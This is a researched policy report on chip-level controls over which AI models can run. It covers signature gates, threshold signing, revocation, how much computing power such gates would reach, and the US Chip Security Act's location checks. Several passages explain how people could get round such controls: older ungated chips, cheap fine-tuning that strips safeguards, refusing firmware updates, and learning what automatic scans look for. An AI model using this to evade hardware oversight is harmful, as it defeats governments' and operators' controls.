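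A chip maker would be a practical choice of signer because it already controls the firmware. But NVIDIA would have an unusually large conflict of interest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, where it has published more than 500 models. NVIDIA would then sell the chips, run the main place to find open models, and decide whether its competitors' models could run. It has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to all developers and support other companies' chips, but that doesn't commit it to signing the models hosted there.

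A government can make rules that bind every company in its territory, and in some countries voters or courts can hold it accountable. According to the LessWrong post, the White House has already evaluated Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, whose public release resumed only after the review. The post also says that most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China and do not go through this process. If American chips ran only models signed with an American key, Chinese developers would have to submit their models to the US government or lose every customer who used those chips.

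An international body could avoid this, if countries could agree on one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the first part of the flexHEG report, suggests there may be no organisation that every country would trust with a detailed view of its AI work. One way around this is to show the organisation less. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that the parties verify together and that can run computations without revealing private data. A model could be tested there, and each country would learn the results without getting the weights. The same report considers verified rules for AI in data centres possible within a few years, without speculative technology, if governments make a serious effort.

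### Two signatures out of three

Several parties can also share the decision. In a two-of-three scheme, the chip holds three public keys and runs a model if it has been signed with at least two of the matching private keys.

The toy model's hash is 28. Suppose that signers A, B and C all have the public key 3, but divide by 33, 55 and 51 respectively. Their signatures would be:

| Signer | Signature | What the chip calculates | Remainder |
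|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 19³ = 6,859, divided by 33 | 28 |
| B | 52 | 52³ = 140,608, divided by 55 | 28 |
| C | 46 | 46³ = 97,336, divided by 51 | 28 |

If B refuses to sign, A and C can still approve the model by supplying 19 and 46. A thief who steals A's key can produce the 19 but neither of the other two numbers, so the chip will not run the model.

In a variant called a threshold signature, the parties hold shares of a single private key. The shares can work like points on a straight line, since any two points determine the line. If the secret is 5, it can be the height at position 0 of a line that rises by 2 at each step. The shares are the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Anyone with two shares can trace the line back to 5, but a single share is consistent with every possible secret. In practical schemes, each party uses its share to make part of a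 signature, so nobody ever has to assemble the whole key. The chip needs to store only one public key and check one signature.

Sharing makes both theft and deadlock less likely. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that two or more of the three are stolen is about 0.03 percent. If each signer is unavailable 5 percent of the time, at least two are unavailable 0.7 percent of the time. A scheme that needed all three would stop whenever any signer was unavailable, which would be 14 percent of the time. These figures assume that the signers fail independently, which isn't true of three agencies that keep their keys in the same brand of security module, or of three governments if one of them can pressure the other two.

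The same rule must apply to the firmware, or the manufacturer could replace the three public keys on its own. The flexHEG memo therefore proposes that several parties jointly authorise the firmware that contains the rules, and renew it regularly.

The choice of threshold is also political. If two of three members must sign, any two can approve a model over the third's objections. If all three must sign, each has a veto, which appeals to a country that fears being outvoted but not to a developer who needs a decision. Neither threshold helps if the members agree to sign models without reviewing them.

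### Publishing instead of judging

Kramer asks whether a model's weights are public instead of whether the model is safe. Outsiders can check this, much as they can check who controls a web address. A signed public list could record the hash of each published model, and a chip could check the list for a model's hash before running it. Somebody would still have to confirm that the file matching each hash was available for download and stayed available.

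Publishing the weights would let independent researchers examine every advanced model, including those with problems their developers would have preferred not to disclose. But nobody could recall a dangerous model once it was published. If OpenAI's chips had been able to run only published weights, for example, the company would have had to release its internal research model, which had strong hacking abilities, to the world before finding out how strong those abilities were.

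Kramer worries that central control would move the problem of alignment from AI systems into the institutions that supervise them, though he does not claim that openness guarantees safety. He also says that the governance of the checking would need careful design. His quorum of three for continued training is an attempt at this, but its members would need some basis for agreeing or refusing, which brings back at least part of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace.

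### Withdrawing a signature

A signer who discovers that an approved model is dangerous can put it on a revocation list or let its approval expire. Windows PCs use both methods for the software that starts them, and Microsoft's original certificates for this expired in 2026.

The firmware of a Windows PC holds a list of certificates and software it accepts and a list of software it must refuse. Changing either list requires a Key Enrollment Key, which sits below a key that the PC's manufacturer usually owns (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's 2011 certificate for updating the lists expired on 24 June 2026, and its 2011 certificate for other companies' boot software expired on 27 June. Its certificate for Windows' own boot loader, also from 2011, had an expiry date of 19 October. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes replacing old certificates as standard practice to keep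 them from becoming a weak point.

According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), PCs that missed the replacement still start and install ordinary Windows updates, but they can't receive new revocations or fixes for the early stages of start-up. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) gives the example of BlackLotus, malicious software found in 2023 that used old, flawed boot loaders to get past Secure Boot until Microsoft revoked them. A PC with only the old certificates has no protection against the next flaw of this kind.

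Microsoft began the replacement in 2024 and was still delivering certificates in July 2026, after the first two had expired. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quotes a Microsoft director calling it one of the largest coordinated maintenance efforts in the history of Windows security, involving millions of different device configurations. PCs running unsupported versions of Windows get the new certificates only if their owners join a programme for extended updates. Expiry can have stricter consequences elsewhere in Windows. TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026) reports that PCs need current Windows Update certificates to keep getting monthly updates.

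The designers of a model gate would face the same choice. If old approvals stayed valid after a certificate expired, owners could keep using their models, but a chip that no longer received revocations could run a dangerous model forever. Suppose a regulator revokes the toy model in version 5 of its list. A chip without internet access still has version 4, so it keeps running the model. The regulator could make chips refuse all models once their list was 30 days old. That would end the use of the revoked model within a month, but an offline hospital that missed an update would lose every other model too.

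Measuring 30 days requires a clock that the owner can't set back. The flexHEG memo describes one with its own power source, behind the same tamper detection as the rest of the security hardware. Gomes says military systems, industrial controls and sensitive government sites may have no connection, and suggests periodic renewal by physical delivery, backed by inspections. In his scheme, a machine that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities rather than shut down immediately.

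Revoking one model doesn't revoke the versions that other people made from it, because each has its own hash. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each fine-tuned model to its parent, and finds that the trees vary widely in size and structure. If every certificate named the model's parent, a regulator could revoke a whole branch at once. This would revoke descendants that share the parent's flaw, but also those whose makers had already fixed it.

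### The load of signing three million models

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. Hugging Face (2026) put the 2025 count at more than 2 million, with users increasingly making derivatives such as fine-tuned models and adapters. If the count was 2 million at the start of 2026, the site gained almost 4,000 models a day. As a rough check, IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026) reports about 2 million new projects of all kinds, including datasets and applications, in the first ten months of the year, or 6,600 a day.

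At 1,000 signatures a second, a signer could sign every model on the list in 53 minutes. Testing the models first, for a signature to show that a model had passed, would take much longer. If the tests for each model occupied an eight-GPU server for one day, testing only the new arrivals would keep 4,000 servers, or 32,000 GPUs, busy. Another 4,000 servers would need more than two years to test the models already on the list. These figures leave out the private models that companies fine-tune and never upload.

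Testing even a single family of models would be a lot of work. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. In the first seven months of 2026, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. Again assuming one server-day per test, testing them all would occupy roughly 1,400 to 1,700 GPUs.

Not every derivative needs the full tests. If somebody has only quantised an approved model, the signer could run the same conversion on the original and compare the hashes, as long as the conversion gives identical results each time. A rule that applied only to very large models would probably exempt most derivatives, since few people have the hardware to alter such models. It would still cover fine-tuned versions of large models, which most need testing.

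Delay would itself be a problem, because a student with a deadline can't wait three weeks for an approval the way a laboratory with a staff of lawyers can. The student would probably give up or use an older GPU if the rule were strict. A lenient rule would let an automatic signer approve anything that passed a quick scan, and people would learn what the scan looked for.

### The dispute over power

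Whoever holds the keys can decide which models run on other people's computers. NVIDIA objected to this kind of control in 2025, after some politicians and commentators had called for ways to disable GPUs remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote for the company that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have any. He noted that GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and argued that a kill switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

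Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was meant to provide strong encryption while letting the government read messages using stored copies of the keys. According to Reber, researchers found basic flaws that would have allowed tampering, the stored keys were an obvious target, and the government's access undermined confidence in the product.

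The comparison fits some gates better than others. The Clipper keys gave access to private messages, whereas a thief who stole a key that only signs models could approve forbidden models but not read a hospital's files. Much of Reber's case is also against secret controls that work without the owner's knowledge, and the flexHEG designs would be public. His point about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Attackers who could forge revocations or stop renewals could shut down the radar and the scanners along with the chatbots. Publishing the design would do little to stop them if they had the right keys.

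NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to resist anything that makes its chips less attractive. It has accepted some control over its customers' hardware, since its GPUs refuse firmware it hasn't signed and its mining limit slowed a lawful use of cards people had bought. Neither restriction was optional, unlike the user-controlled software features that Reber accepts.

Rohlf compares hardware governance to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games. In both cases, a machine enforces somebody else's rules against its owner. Many people tolerate this in a games console because they can do everything else on another computer. If every powerful AI chip had a gate, they would have no such alternative. Aas expected a similar change on the web. Once every site needed a certificate, he wrote, certificate authorities would be gatekeepers for online speech,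 so their mistakes would amount to censorship. A model signer could likewise refuse to sign a model because of its politics and give safety as the reason.

If the signers were all in Washington and Beijing, poorer countries could lose access to open-weight models, which are among their few ways to get AI that they control. Gomes, an adviser to Brazil's Federal District, cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Most other countries can't train leading models themselves. Gomes also expects that restrictions without a good alternative would drive people to smuggled chips and unsupervised services. He would give regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur their own authorities, which would check compliance, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law.

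Supporters of flexHEG answer the objection about power by trying to prevent any single party from holding it. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) calls for fully open-source, auditable mechanisms, so that every party to an agreement can trust them. A group of countries could set the rules together. The chips could confirm a general statement, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing anything else about the run. The memo from the same year argues that checks inside the chip would remove the need for a central chip register, location tracking or even human inspectors.

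These measures protect well against spying and hidden functions, but less well against the open misuse of a legitimate power. An auditor can confirm that a chip accepts signatures from exactly the right keys, but can't stop the keyholders from refusing a harmless model by a proper vote. A privacy-preserving check would then enforce the refusal without collecting any information about the person affected.

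The hardware could limit what the signers can do. If approvals were permanent, like the flexHEG report's irrevocably allowed workloads, a new government could not switch off the models that a hospital or a newspaper already relied on, but nobody could withdraw approval from a dangerous model either.

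## Which chips would be covered and what the law requires

A gate restricts only the chips that contain it. If NVIDIA began selling a GPU that would not run unsigned models, the owner of a forbidden model could still run it on an older GPU, another company's chip, or an ordinary processor with enough memory. The effect of a signature rule therefore depends on how much computing power it leaves out and what people can do with that power.

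### The chips already in use

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that this total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. NVIDIA's chips supplied over 60 percent of it. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, supplied much of the rest, while AMD and Chinese makers such as Huawei had smaller shares. If growth continued at that rate, the total would be near 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

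None of these chips is known to have a model gate, but fast growth would soon make them a minority. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power when a rule takes effect, the total triples every year, and nobody throws anything away:

| Years after the rule | Total | Share with a gate if every new chip complies | Share with a gate if 60 percent of new computing power complies |
|---|---|---|---|
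| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 300 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 900 | 89% | 53% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 96% | 58% |

The last column approximates what would happen if only NVIDIA complied. The share could then never exceed 60 percent, however long the rule lasted. Slower growth would also delay the change. If chip makers added only 50 units a year and all complied, the share would be 60 percent after three years instead of 96 percent.

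The 100 original units remain at the end and provide a lot of computing power. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1, and 15 million H100s would make more than 900 clusters of that size. Most of these chips belong to companies that do not want to break the rule. A secret project would struggle to collect 16,000 of them unnoticed, but it would need far fewer to run a model that someone else had trained.

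### Training a model and running one

Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. A gaming card that managed 50 trillion operations a second would need about 24,000 years to do the same training. Ten thousand of these cards would need about two and a half years even if they worked together perfectly, which they could not do because gaming cards lack the fast connections that training on many chips requires. For at least the next few years, anyone who wants to train a leading model will need large numbers of data-centre chips.

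Running a finished model takes far less hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an altered version of which was among Hugging Face's trending models in October 2026, has about 27 billion weights. They take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on one H100, or 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on a gaming card from 2020.

Speed depends mostly on how fast the hardware can read the weights that each fragment of text requires. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each fragment. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 500 gigabytes, and the hardware reads 16 of them for each fragment. The table gives the shortest possible time for a 500-word answer, which is about 670 fragments, and real systems are slower. It assumes that Qwen3.8-27B uses all its weights for every fragment.

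| Model at 4 bits per weight | Hardware | Reading speed | 500-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | H100 | 3,000 GB/s | 3 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Gaming card from 2020 (RTX 3090) | 936 GB/s | 10 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Desktop PC without a graphics card | 90 GB/s | 1.7 minutes |
| Kimi K2 | Server processor with 768 GB of memory | 460 GB/s | 23 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | Desktop PC reading the weights from its drive | 7 GB/s | 26 minutes |

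The desktop PC in the third row generates text about as fast as most people read. Even the speed in the last row would be tolerable for someone with a single dangerous question, but it would be useless for a company with a million customers or an attacker who wanted thousands of AI agents working at once. Gates on new data-centre chips could therefore limit the scale on which people use a forbidden model long before the gates could stop its use.

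Fine-tuning takes less computing power than training a model from scratch but more than running one. One gaming card is often enough to train a small adapter, so people can remove many models' safeguards and run the modified models on hardware the law doesn't cover.

Old chips that the law doesn't cover are awkward for a rule based on signed weights. They matter least for training leading models, because they soon become too few and too slow for that work. But the rule suits only finished models, which old chips can still run.

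### Updating old chips or waiting for new ones

A firmware update could bring chips that people already own under the rule. In 2024 Petrie estimated that chip makers could put licences into firmware within a year, and that changes to the chips themselves would take two to four years. More than two years later, no chip maker is known to have released either the firmware or the modified chips.

Software that reports a chip's location has moved faster. In May 2025, NVIDIA still said publicly that it couldn't track its products after selling them. By December, it had privately demonstrated a way to do so through an update that customers could choose to install, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, which became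 generally available in May 2026. A program on the server collects data from its GPUs and sends it to an NVIDIA-run service. The tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the last two, it can also confirm cryptographically that the parts are genuine and that nobody has changed their configuration.

This shows that NVIDIA can get new monitoring software to customers within months. But Fleet Intelligence only reads data and cannot stop a GPU, and the chip would still work if its owner removed the software. A licence check would have to go into the firmware, where a mistake could shut down a customer's whole data centre, so NVIDIA would need to test it much more carefully.

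New chips take longer. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the first ones would go on sale between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, by Petrie's estimate. Based on Petrie and Aarne's figures, older chips would then drop out of frontier use between 2030 and 2034. Those older chips could still run downloaded models after that.

An update is quicker, but owners can refuse it. It would give them nothing except a new way for their chips to stop. A smuggler has the strongest reason to refuse and the least need for NVIDIA's help. The update therefore has to come with something the owner wants:

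- **Export permission.** Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August of that year, would have had the US Commerce Department speed up export licences for chips with improved security. This rewards the manufacturer and future buyers but not someone who already has the chip.
- **Warranty.** NVIDIA could refuse to repair or support GPUs with old firmware. The threat fades as the hardware ages, and smuggled chips may have no warranty to lose.
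- **Future purchases.** NVIDIA could sell its next generation only to customers who had updated the last one. That would matter a great deal to a growing cloud company and very little to a buyer who already had enough chips.

NVIDIA has begun to attach conditions of this kind. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA would also inspect customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small fraction of the millions NVIDIA has sold. The company hasn't disclosed when the requirement starts or what happens to a customer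 who refuses.

### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from booting

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic US representative from Illinois and former particle physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill on exported AI chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), it would have regulators write rules for tracking the chips and for keeping them from booting without a proper export licence.

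The tracking part relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip appear farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this would show roughly which country a chip was in. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, knew far less than that at the time.

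Foster said NVIDIA's chips already had much of the technology needed for tracking. Reuters reported that the boot lock would be more complicated to build, and Foster proposed starting discussions about it with chip makers. Like the offline licences described earlier, it would lock the chip rather than the model.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) later that month, with Foster among the original cosponsors. The bill kept the first half of Foster's plan. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

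The bill kept the boot lock only as a subject for study. Within a year, the department would have had to examine further safeguards, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. If it found any appropriate, it would have had to require them within another two years. Workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing, was the closest the bill came to a check on models.

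The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the location mechanism could give attackers a way in and that the study could lead to slowed-down chips or a kill switch.

The August 2025 draft removed both items from the study. It gave the department a year to introduce location checks, and stated that nothing in the text required a kill switch or a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area).

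On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees to carry it out, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expected the department to deny more export licences. The bill's sponsors, however, had predicted in the 2025 text that secure chips could be exported in larger numbers and to more countries.

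Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. Huizenga offered a revised text for the House version in June. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office, stated that the Senate version would include it, together with two other measures on chips and chip-making equipment for China. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May, is a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines from smuggling cases (Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

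In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still not law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman who had to consent to the Act did so on 3 December, and that negotiators had changed the three measures very little. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, and the President had to sign it.

### What the law would require

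The most detailed recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from June. The final version may differ in places. Under the June text, advanced AI chips sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

1. regular audits or stock checks at the customer's site;
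2. regular statements from a reliable company, usually an American one, that it still controls all its chips;
3. location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server;
4. some other method that gives similar confidence.

A company could therefore comply by having someone count its GPUs. The text does not direct the department to require hardware changes for location checks, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States. It also excludes ordinary processors and any chip not designed or marketed for data centres. The law would not cover any of the uncovered machines in the earlier table, from the gaming card to the large server processor.

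If the President signed such a text at the end of December 2026, the department would have to send Congress a first report by late July 2027, issue draft rules by late September and issue final rules by the end of that year. A study of improvements would be due by the end of 2028, and the department could then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are far too slow. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, adds that owners could move incriminating equipment before a "periodic" audit, so inspections should be random or come with very little notice.

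Later versions weakened the text in other ways too. The 2025 bill required the department to impose any further safeguards it found appropriate, but the committee's version changed "shall" to "may". The committee's version also required the final rules to make companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, but in June that became optional as well.

The June text states only that the law does not direct the department to require kill switches, meaning features that could disable a chip without due process. It does not ban them, and it leaves the department's other powers over exports intact. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft as prohibiting such features. The department's study can also cover "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use that the department thinks appropriate. A future administration might try to use that phrase to justify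 a boot lock or a workload check, but it would have to argue that the law allowed something Congress had twice chosen not to mention, and the chip makers would probably sue.

### Checking where a chip is does not check what it runs

Location checks confirm where a chip is but don't verify the model running on it. A GPU in an approved data centre in Malaysia can pass every location check while running a stolen model, an uncensored one or one that failed every safety test.

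A location check would also leave buyers free to run any model on chips that reach China legally, since it would only confirm that the chips were in the right place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and NVIDIA has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

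A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent GPUs in another country over the internet without importing any. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In some cases, the operator of a data centre needs a licence for chips it already has. The rule is based on who the customer is, and it also doesn't restrict which models the chips run.

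No jurisdiction appears to require AI models to carry signatures or chips to check for them. The closest rules apply to companies. China requires providers to register many public chatbots with the authorities, and the European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. A company that broke these rules could face penalties, but its GPUs would still run the model.

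### Supporters, chip makers and Beijing

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mainly cite chip smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs to be confident that they won't end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* traces the bill to a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed its model with restricted NVIDIA chips. DeepSeek has released its leading models with open weights, but the bill's supporters want to keep companies like it from getting chips, not to stop people from running models that have already been released.

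American chip makers opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) called the bill's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that working prototypes already existed on H100s. It also complained of a catch-22, because trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before anyone was allowed to deploy it worldwide.

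NVIDIA belongs to the association, but Foster says the company's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing, but in technical discussions they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this. Less than three weeks later, it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so it is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for recent GPUs whose owners cooperate. The same argument would be much stronger against a model gate, which nobody has shown working on a commercial GPU.

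The Chinese government objected before the United States had required anything. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to meet US export limits for China. The US government had just let NVIDIA resume selling it. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but it pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and asked NVIDIA for documents showing that the H20 was safe.

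NVIDIA denied that its products had any, and it made its general argument against kill switches in the same weeks. But on 5 August, White House official Michael Kratsios confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times (2025)). NVIDIA could truthfully say that the H20 had no such feature, but it couldn't promise that a future law wouldn't require one. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In July 2026, when the three chip measures were heading for the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

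Buyers can't inspect a closed GPU's firmware, so suspicion isn't unreasonable. Beijing also has a commercial reason to encourage that suspicion, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so losing Chinese customers would no longer cost it much, and buyers elsewhere matter more. A cloud company in Southeast Asia or the Gulf might accept a location check to get the best chips, but a gate that ran only models signed with an American key would restrict it more. A customer that relied on a Chinese open-weight model would have a practical reason to buy from Huawei, whatever it thought about backdoors.

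Each such sale would also reduce the share of chips that the gate covers. If a fifth of new computing power came from makers without gates, at most 80 percent of it could have a gate. Chinese makers can't yet supply that much, so most buyers would have to keep using American chips for now. Even so, under the June text, the Commerce Department would assess every year how competitive foreign chips had become. It could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American companies and the department's other export powers had failed to solve the problem. A model gate would probably need a similar waiver, and using it would leave still more chips that can run any model.
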